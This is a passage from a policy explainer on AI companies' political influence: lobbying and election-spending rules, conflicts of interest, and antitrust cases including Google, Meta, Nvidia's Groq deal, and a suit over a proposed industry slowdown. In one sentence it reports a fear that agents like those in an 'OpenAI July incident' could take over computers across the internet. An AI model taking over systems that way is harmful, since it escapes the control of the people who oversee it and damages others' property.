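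In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the EU's lobbying register did not cover unscheduled meetings, phone calls or emails. A company that files false information risks removal from the register and loss of access, but not a fine. Britain's statutory register is narrower because it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so an AI company's own staff do not appear on it.

### Independent spending

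In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent election spending by corporations. A five-justice majority held that such spending does not corrupt candidates or appear to, because the candidates don't control it. A lower court then allowed groups that spend independently to accept unlimited donations, which created super PACs. Companies still can't donate directly to federal candidates, and an individual could give a candidate at most $7,000 for the 2026 primary and general election combined. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future more than 3,500 times that amount.

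In *Citizens United*, the Court also upheld disclosure requirements by 8 votes to 1, as the Brennan Center stresses. Congress could therefore close the gap that allows dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors are not public, without overturning the decision. A super PAC must name its donors, but one of those donors can be a nonprofit that does not name its own. A nonprofit that buys campaign advertisements must report them to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but usually doesn't have to report who paid for its general budget, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*.

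Federal contractors face a stricter rule and may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or super PACs. This rule matters for AI because in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But the ban applies to the company holding the contract, not its executives, so Brockman could give $25 million as a private citizen. Anthropic's condition on its own gift, whatever the reason for it, also helps the company comply with the ban.

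Super PAC spending stops being independent if the candidate requests it or helps plan it. The FEC also looks for less direct links, such as a consultant who recently worked for both the campaign and the super PAC. A candidate can still post preferred messages and video footage on a public website for any super PAC to copy, and since 2024 the FEC has let campaigns and outside groups coordinate door-to-door canvassing. The coordination rules protect against secret planning, but a legislator can know who paid for $8 million of advertisements without any contact with the super PAC.

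Enforcement is another weakness. The FEC has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation. In spring 2025, it fell below the minimum number of members needed to vote.

On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding how they spent their money, according to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the two committees' spending, over $10 million, went to two Delaware companies registered on the same day at mail centres. The committees' own reports list the payments, but it is only an allegation that the committees broke the law. If the allegation is right, outsiders can't check whether the committees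 shared consultants with the candidates they supported.

### Officials with stakes in AI

The main conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances. It applies to a "particular matter", such as an export licence for one company or a rule for a small group of developers, and may not cover a broad policy on the whole economy. The White House can also waive the ban for an official whose stake it considers too small to affect their judgement.

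David Sacks worked on AI policy under such waivers. He was a special government employee, appointed to work no more than 130 days in a year, which let him keep his job at his venture capital firm. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported, after analysing his disclosures, that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money.

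The holdings and waivers are public, but the allegation that he steered policy to increase his wealth is unproved. Working within a valid waiver is legal even if the work raises the value of the holdings he kept. After the election, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that executives at his firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump AI nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Conflict-of-interest law doesn't cover the political activity of an official's business partners.

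Elon Musk held the same kind of part-time post until May 2025, less than two months before xAI won its Pentagon contract. Three rivals won awards with the same maximum value, which makes it harder to infer favouritism from the timing.

The conflict-of-interest statute does not cover the president. In May 2025 MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi government and an investor in OpenAI and xAI, used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company for a $2 billion investment. Two weeks later Trump announced an agreement to give the United Arab Emirates access to advanced AI chips. The *New York Times* investigated both deals and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered for the other. The bribery statute would apply if there were such evidence, but an official subject to the conflict rules might have had to stay out of the chip decision even without proof of a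 deal.

Members of Congress are exempt as well. They must report their share trades within 45 days but may vote on AI bills while owning shares in Nvidia.

### Moving between industry and office

Someone who joins the government from an AI company must usually stay out of matters involving that company for a year. The restriction covers a contract with the former employer but generally not a rule that affects every developer, even though such a rule may be worth far more to the company.

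The rules for officials who leave government are also narrow. Former officials may never lobby the government on a specific contract or case they worked on personally. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and former senators may not lobby Congress for two. The rules mostly cover contacts with officials, so a former Senate aide can join a developer immediately, plan its lobbying and tell a colleague whom to call. They also don't stop an official from being lenient in the hope of a job, unless the official is already negotiating for one with a company the decision affects.

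### Proposals and objections

The DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend money on federal campaigns, including Public First Action and any similar group on the industry's side, to name their major donors. Opponents object that donors have a right to associate privately. An OpenAI engineer who gives to a group that campaigns against OpenAI's president has a reason to want privacy. The $10,000 threshold used in versions of the bill would protect most such people. The Supreme Court is more sceptical of disclosure outside elections, and in 2021 it struck down California's demand that charities give the state their donor lists.

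Congress could also extend the contractor ban to executives and major shareholders. Connecticut already bars the principals of state contractors from giving to candidates for state office, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2010. Extending the ban to super PAC donations would be harder to defend, because courts regard independent spending as speech rather than a gift to a candidate.

Campaign Legal Center wants tighter coordination rules and, ultimately, an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires. Ending unlimited spending would require either a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, which 38 states would have to approve. Opponents argue that incumbents would then write limits on criticism of themselves. A ban would also have stopped Public First from answering Leading the Future, while companies would have kept their lobbying staff.

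Public financing avoids that problem by adding money instead of restricting it. Under one proposal in Congress, the government would match small donations six to one. A candidate with 10,000 donors who each gave $50 would receive $500,000 from them and $3 million in matching funds. That is less than half of what Leading the Future spent against Bores, but it might be enough for a candidate to answer the advertisements. The government can't increase the match when a super PAC attacks a candidate, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that such triggers penalise the other side's speech.

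Longer cooling-off periods, and rules that also cover behind-the-scenes advice, would close much of the gap in the revolving-door laws, but they would also make it harder to recruit experts. A five-year ban on working for any frontier developer, for example, would rule out most of the best-paid jobs in the field for a government specialist in testing frontier models, and the government is already short of AI staff. A shorter ban limited to companies the tester had evaluated would drive away fewer experts, though those companies' rivals could still make offers.

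Selling the investments is a cheaper remedy for conflicts of interest. A full-time official who must sell shares can defer capital gains tax by reinvesting the proceeds in approved assets such as diversified funds. Special government employees can't, so an AI investor who joins part-time has a financial reason to ask for a waiver instead. Congress could extend the deferral to special government employees and bar waivers for large stakes in the industry they advise on.

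## Can antitrust enforcement limit the power of AI developers?

Anti-corruption rules restrict some of the ways companies turn money into political influence. Antitrust law could act earlier, by limiting the market power that brings in the money. The most relevant American provisions are section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers the conduct of dominant companies, and section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers mergers. Another part of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors.

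### What an enforcer has to prove

Having a monopoly is legal, but section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation. Since 1966 the Supreme Court has required proof that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by some means other than a better product, good business judgement or luck. Paying phone makers to shut out rivals can meet the second requirement, but building the best model can't.

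Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans a company from acquiring shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The enforcer has to show only that harm is likely, so it can sue before the harm happens. Federal enforcers usually start with a concentration score, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market, the score is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the third company buys the fourth, their combined 30 percent adds 900 instead of 500, and the score rises to 3,400. Under the current merger guidelines, enforcers presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the score by more than 100 to a total above 1,800, though the companies can try to rebut that presumption.

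Both laws depend on how a court defines the market. A company might handle 60 percent of chatbot conversations but only 10 percent of all the questions people ask chatbots and search engines. Neither law prohibits a company from having too much influence in Washington, so any reduction in capture would be a by-product of a competition case.

### Where the power lies

A frontier model needs chips for training, cloud data centres to run on, and a way to reach users. Each of these layers has its own dominant companies, most of which are not well-known AI developers.

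The chip layer is the most concentrated. In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the company's share of high-end data centre chips at roughly 90 percent, with buyers waiting for supplies. Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips, including OpenAI. In a quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) valued its stakes in private companies at $42.3 billion in April 2026, up from $3.2 billion a year earlier.

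Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft and Amazon each held about a third of the British cloud computing market in 2024 and Google 5 to 10 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*. Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft largely control distribution through phones, search, messaging and office software.

Models are the most competitive layer. Several developers are within months of one another in capability, so it is hard to argue that any of them has monopoly power. Google is the exception to this division into layers because it has a strong position in search and phones, sells cloud services, designs its own AI chips and builds frontier models. Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* separates the computing used to train models from the computing used to run them, but cautions that nobody has yet established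 that such layers are markets in the legal sense.

### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing power from companies that invest in them. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the study found that the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to share the developers' revenue and some exclusivity, and that the partners shared key resources, staff and intellectual property. The study also warned, under "areas to watch", that such deals could restrict other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and make it costlier for a developer to change suppliers.

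Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from the "areas to watch" section. They argued that staff had looked at only three partnerships in less than a year, too little to support speculation about the future, and that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". They also thought early regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". But they agreed that the FTC should watch for large technology companies trying to control AI developers to blunt a threat. Ferguson became FTC chairman days later.

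The dissenters' objection to the evidence had some merit, because the study described contracts and did not measure their effects. It is also unclear whether the partnerships help or harm competition. Without their cloud partners' money, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become rivals to Google. Anthropic's two cloud investors compete with each other, so neither can easily dictate terms to it.

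### Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search with contracts that made its search engine the default on Apple's and other companies' devices. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for these deals, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, divides what he ordered instead into three parts:

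- Google may still pay to be the default, but its contracts can last only a year and can't tie one Google service to another.
- Google must share parts of its web index and data on users' searches with qualified competitors.
- Google must license its search results and text adverts to those competitors for five years.

A competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and less later, so it must answer most of them some other way. Sharma expects the limits on contracts to achieve little because no other company can outbid Google. Sharma also points out that soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to a multi-year deal to put Google's Gemini model into Siri.

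The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out licence terms and privacy safeguards (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google asked Mehta to pause the data-sharing order during its appeal. He refused for the time being because any sharing was months away, and told the government to give 45 days' notice before it begins.

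AI companies have a direct interest in the result. Google wants the appeals court to exclude companies such as OpenAI from the data, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covers and that the companies are succeeding without its help. In November, the technical committee told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's search results under conditions that block "grounding", the use of search results as source material for a chatbot's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Those conditions would make the results considerably less useful to a chatbot company.

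The government has appealed as well, seeking to end Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court will hear the case in January 2027, more than six years after the Justice Department sued. In a separate advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also rejected a break-up in September 2026 and ordered Google to change its conduct, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

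### Meta

The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency had allowed at the time. On 18 November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta does not hold a monopoly in social networking. AP (2026) reported in January that the FTC would appeal.

The dispute is mostly about when Meta must have had a monopoly. The FTC argues that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had one when the agency sued, not when the trial took place (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Meta answers that it has no monopoly now because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. The same appeals court will also hear this case in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

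If Meta wins its argument that the government must prove a current monopoly, section 2 of the Sherman Act will be hard to use against AI companies. A developer could dominate chatbots for three years, drive out competitors, and lose its lead by the time the trial starts in the fifth year. A court might then find no monopoly. But if a past monopoly were enough, a judge could break up a company to fix a problem that no longer existed.

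### Musk's case against OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a case that concerns a frontier developer's own position in the chatbot market. The complaint, quoted in MacTech's *Federal judge blocks Elon Musk’s ridiculous lawsuit against Apple* (2026), alleges that an exclusive deal made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. The deal allegedly gave OpenAI billions of prompts from hundreds of millions of phones, making it harder for competitors such as Musk's Grok to grow and improve.

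Apple left the case in September 2026 under a confidential settlement. OpenAI has asked the judge to decide the remaining claims without a trial, arguing that its iPhone integration is not exclusive. If he refuses, a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case over three or four days from 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Musk lost a separate suit over OpenAI's shift towards profit in May, when a jury in Oakland found that he had filed it too late.

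Apple's later deal with Google helps OpenAI's defense, because it is harder to argue that rivals are locked out of a phone that includes a rival's model, though the deal doesn't settle the claim that exclusivity did damage earlier. The plaintiffs also have an obvious commercial motive, but American antitrust law deliberately lets injured competitors sue, partly because public enforcers miss cases or decline to bring them.

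### How Nvidia got Groq's technology and staff

Groq, a start-up unrelated to Musk's chatbot Grok, designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. The basic threshold in December 2025 was $126.4 million, and Nvidia's deal with Groq was worth more than 100 times that. The companies arranged it as follows:

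1. On 24 December 2025 they announced that Groq would give Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its chip technology. Enforcers generally treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of an asset, but not one that leaves the owner free to license others.
2. Nvidia hired Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other important staff. Hiring people does not normally require a filing.
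3. Groq continued as a separate company, so Nvidia did not have to buy its shares.
4. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Press reports had put the price at $20 billion.
5. On 16 March 2026, less than three months later, Nvidia announced an inference processor that uses Groq's technology.

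Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia effectively bought Groq. Other companies can still license the technology in theory, but the people who would have improved it now work for Nvidia. The senators also cite reports that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips until the deal ended the talks, and that OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia.

Nvidia's accounts support the senators. The company booked $14.4 billion of the roughly $17 billion as goodwill and only $2.5 billion as technology. Goodwill is the part of the price that a buyer can't assign to identifiable assets, and it includes the value of a trained workforce. American accounting rules allow it only when a company has acquired a business. But merger law has its own definitions, so the accounts don't settle whether Nvidia had to notify regulators.

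A federal regulation tells enforcers to disregard any device meant to avoid a merger filing and to look at the substance of the deal. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid filing, according to a September report (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia's spokesperson described the deal as "the American system working as designed". The maximum penalty for failing to file is about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. That is roughly a tenth of one percent of what Nvidia paid, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company making a deal of that size.

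Section 7 is the larger threat because it applies whether or not a company had to file. David Wong argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that know-how and staff are assets, and that moving them to a competitor can count as an acquisition, according to Mogin Law's summary. A court might also accept that a merger can do harm before a young company has won much of the market. According to Cooley's *2026 Antitrust Outlook*, a judge blocked a merger between two makers of heart valve devices in January 2026 because it would have ended their competition to innovate. Their devices were still in clinical trials, whereas Groq already had chips on the market.

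Winning such a case might not restore much competition, because a judge can order a company to sell a factory but can't order engineers to return to their old employer. A judge could still require Nvidia to license any improvements it makes to Groq's chips, or to get approval for similar deals in future.

The technique is now common. Microsoft paid $650 million in a deal through which it hired the chief executive of the start-up Inflection, and Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and key staff from the coding company Windsurf. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* noted in January 2026 that regulators had not unwound any of these deals. Ferguson said the FTC was beginning to examine them, but blamed the Biden administration's aggressive merger enforcement for encouraging them. Mogin Law accepts that some of the deals may help competition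 by giving start-ups capital and customers. Founders and investors may also be more willing to start a chip company if they know that a large company can pay them for it later.

Europe and Britain have not blocked such a deal either. The European Commission examined Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff but took no decision because of rules on its jurisdiction. Britain's regulator decided that merger law covered the hiring, then cleared it, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would make it easier to examine deals that remove a young competitor.

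### Europe and Britain open up the platforms

European enforcers have moved faster on bundling, in which a company uses one popular product to promote another. Meta kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp by changing its terms, then offered to let them back for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access for up to three years while an antitrust investigation continues. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the Commission, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that regulators must act when damage "can happen quickly". Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

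Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other huge companies free use of a service that European businesses pay for. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that AI assistants don't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

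The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which imposes standing duties on a few designated "gatekeepers" without requiring an enforcer to prove harm in each case. In July 2026 the Commission issued two decisions under the Act. One specifies how Google must open Android features, such as voice activation, to competing AI assistants. The other specifies how it must share search data, including with AI services that search the web. Google has appealed against both, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

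Britain has a similar regime, under which the CMA proposes to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. It would then examine whether customers can freely choose alternatives to Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that a final decision is due by February 2027 and that Microsoft disputes the findings and says Copilot works alongside competing products.

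These actions mostly restrain the companies that control distribution. OpenAI is among the immediate beneficiaries, gaining access to WhatsApp, Android and perhaps Google's search data. Antitrust can therefore make a frontier developer more powerful by weakening an older technology company that restricted its access to users or data.

### Would less market power mean less capture?

The case for antitrust as a remedy for capture has three premises:

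- concentrated markets give companies political power;
- enforcement makes markets less concentrated;
- companies in less concentrated markets have less political power.

Stigler's conjecture that concentrated industries suffer less from free-riding is one reason to accept the first premise. The economists Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti compared American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found large, lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, with weaker evidence of an increase in campaign contributions. This supports the premise, although more spending on lobbying does not necessarily bring more influence, and companies that plan to merge may also have growing political needs.

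Industries with thousands of firms also lobby effectively. The National Association of Realtors, which represents more than a million American estate agents, spent over $80 million on federal lobbying in 2024. That is an average of more than $20 million a quarter, compared with very roughly $11.7 million for Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together in the third quarter of 2026. The United States has about 17,000 franchised car dealerships, and most states restrict carmakers' direct sales to the public, which protects the dealers.

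Such groups overcome the free-rider problem by giving members something they can't get elsewhere. In many areas, for example, estate agents must join the association to use the local database of homes for sale. These groups also have members in every legislator's district, unlike Nvidia. Concentration is therefore only one of the ways an industry can gain political power.

Enforcement has sometimes made a market much less concentrated. After the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, the company's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent to less than half by the late 1990s. Nothing comparable has happened yet in the markets that matter for AI. Judges have twice refused to break up Google, Meta won at trial, and Nvidia keeps Groq's engineers unless the investigation leads to enforcement action. Enforcement may have deterred companies from proposing some mergers,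 though that effect can't be observed. It also can't change the cost of training a frontier model, which limits the number of developers.

The evidence that lower concentration weakens political power is the thinnest. When AT&T was broken up, its local networks became seven regional companies, which lobbied for years for permission to sell long-distance calls. Congress gave them a way to get it in 1996, so the breakup did not stop them from influencing legislation. But they now had to argue against the long-distance carriers, and Congress required them to open their local networks to competitors first. The breakup seems to have helped legislators by setting companies in the industry against one another.

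AI shows some of the same pattern. Anthropic has funded the opponents of a super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president and venture capitalists, so legislators hear more than one industry position on preemption. But antitrust enforcement did not cause that split, and it wouldn't help on questions where every company wants the same thing. Ten small developers can oppose a testing rule through one trade association, just as three large ones can.

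Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion needs all of them. If the first is 80 percent likely, the second 40 percent likely given the first, and the third 50 percent likely given both, the chance that all three are true is only 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16 percent. These numbers are invented, and someone with more faith in the courts would choose higher ones. Even if a premise is false, the ordinary reasons for antitrust remain, such as lower prices and more choice.

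Antitrust lawsuits can also help against capture without breaking up a company, because plaintiffs can demand the private emails often needed to prove it. The FTC's case against Meta revealed a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". A case about an AI developer's dealings with competitors might similarly reveal messages about why it supported or opposed a particular rule.

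### Would more competition make AI less safe?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would prefer fewer frontier developers. In the payoff table for two companies, caution was the better choice only if a company was more than 75 percent sure that its rival was being careful. A company that is 90 percent sure of each rival separately can be 81 percent sure that two rivals are both careful, but only 73 percent sure of three, which falls below that threshold. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. It similarly finds that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

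Evidence from other industries suggests that competition can weaken safety when customers don't value safety. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that testing stations with more local competitors were more lenient. Drivers wanted to pass and could go to another station if they failed. Customers of AI companies may similarly prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, though a bank choosing a model to handle its accounts has good reason to pay for a careful one.

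The EU's competition chief says competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. There are good arguments for this view. If hospitals, banks and governments all depend on one model, a single flaw can hit all of them at once, and they can't easily switch. A regulator with several developers to compare can see whose tests are unusually weak. A government that depends on one supplier may also hesitate to shut it down, so even if a monopoly were safer day to day, it could be much harder to control when something goes wrong.

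How much these arguments conflict depends on the layer. Letting rival assistants onto WhatsApp affects which companies reach users but probably does little to speed up frontier training directly. More competition in chips could speed it up a lot, because cheaper and more plentiful chips would allow every developer to train larger models. Someone who wants both a slower race and less concentrated power could therefore support the European orders on distribution but have mixed feelings about the Nvidia investigation. At the model layer, the worry about racing is a reason not to create new competitors by force, but a weak reason to let existing ones merge, because two companies would race just as hard if each thought the other was reckless.

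Safety would also be a difficult defence to use in court. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. If OpenAI merged with such a project to keep that promise, section 7 of the Clayton Act would still apply. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that wider social or economic benefits could not justify a merger that harmed competition.

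### Can enforcers resist political pressure?

Antitrust enforcers are themselves targets for capture, as recent events at the Justice Department suggest. Gail Slater, who ran the department's antitrust division, left after less than a year. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that she was ousted after lobbyists close to Trump's movement appealed to her team's superiors to end the monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. The department settled the case, and her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, defended the settlement and said that lobbyists "weren’t created in 2025". He left in June, and the Senate has not yet confirmed a permanent head, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The Nvidia investigation therefore began while the division had no confirmed head.

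Trump also fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. The administration's AI plan that July called for a review of the agency's existing investigations to ensure none advanced legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

Political control can produce unjustified cases as well as abandoned ones. White & Case expects the administration to use antitrust law against what it regards as viewpoint discrimination. In 2025 the FTC allowed two advertising companies to merge only after they agreed not to steer advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. A government could apply the same idea to a developer whose chatbot it considers biased, and the threat of a case might be enough to make the developer change the chatbot.

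In January 2025, while the CMA was investigating Amazon's cloud business, Britain's business secretary removed the regulator's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, as PYMNTS's *UK Antitrust Regulator Targets Microsoft Over Cloud Services Dominance* reports. The CMA's inquiry group still recommended a formal investigation of Amazon and Microsoft that summer. The CMA has since chosen to negotiate changes with both companies and keep the option of an investigation. That could be a sign of pressure or a sensible way to get results sooner.

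Other cases have survived changes of government. The Justice Department sued Google in Trump's first term, won under Biden, and asked for tougher remedies in Trump's second term. It is also investigating Nvidia, although Jensen Huang is close to the president. States and injured companies can also sue without the federal government. After the Justice Department settled with Live Nation, a group of states continued the case, and in April 2026 a jury found that the company had broken antitrust law.

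## Does antitrust law prevent AI companies from slowing down together?

Any AI company may slow down on its own, for any reason. If it agrees with its competitors to slow down together, the agreement may break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the part of American antitrust law that covers agreements between companies. No court has ruled on such an agreement among AI developers, but the question became urgent in autumn 2026.

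### The call to pace the frontier

By June 2026 Anthropic's research institute had written that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents in OpenAI's July incident could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps:

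1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, so the antitrust problem comes from agreeing on standards and speed. Amodei suggested such an agreement could limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. He wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google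 made illegal agreement* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support the same day, but they did not commit to the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Altman also said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

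On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the statements of 12 September, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, but accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for rules or exemptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

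Enforcers responded mostly unfavorably to the waiver request. A 15 September report quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that AI has no exemption from existing law. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law had room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. A legal commentary on Mondaq collects these remarks and reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance.

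By early December neither agency had announced such guidance, and Congress had passed no exemption. The lawsuit was still at an early stage. SpaceXAI had tried to separate its part of the case and send it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement.

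### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their justification. They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or limit output. A plaintiff needs to prove only that the companies made such an agreement.

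Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a defined market. The companies can then try to show that it also helped competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Such cases take years and defendants usually win them, so the choice of test often decides the result.

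Losing an antitrust suit over a slowdown can be expensive. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. They paid $1.2 billion over those six months, so they lost $60 million, which the law triples to $180 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. The Justice Department can also prosecute section 1 violations as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years, though it normally prosecutes only agreements that fall under the per se rule.

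A joint promise to pause model development looks like a limit on output. The companies could reply that they would still be selling their existing models, but enforcers have challenged agreements to hold back new technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI pause would resemble these agreements more in form than in purpose, because it would delay the hazard rather than a safeguard.

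*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, gives developers some hope. The Supreme Court called limits on output ordinarily illegal per se, but declined to apply that rule because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some restraints. Judges have never seen a pause triggered by a failed safety test, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement.

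### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

Even under the rule of reason, developers would have to overcome *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed structures kill people.

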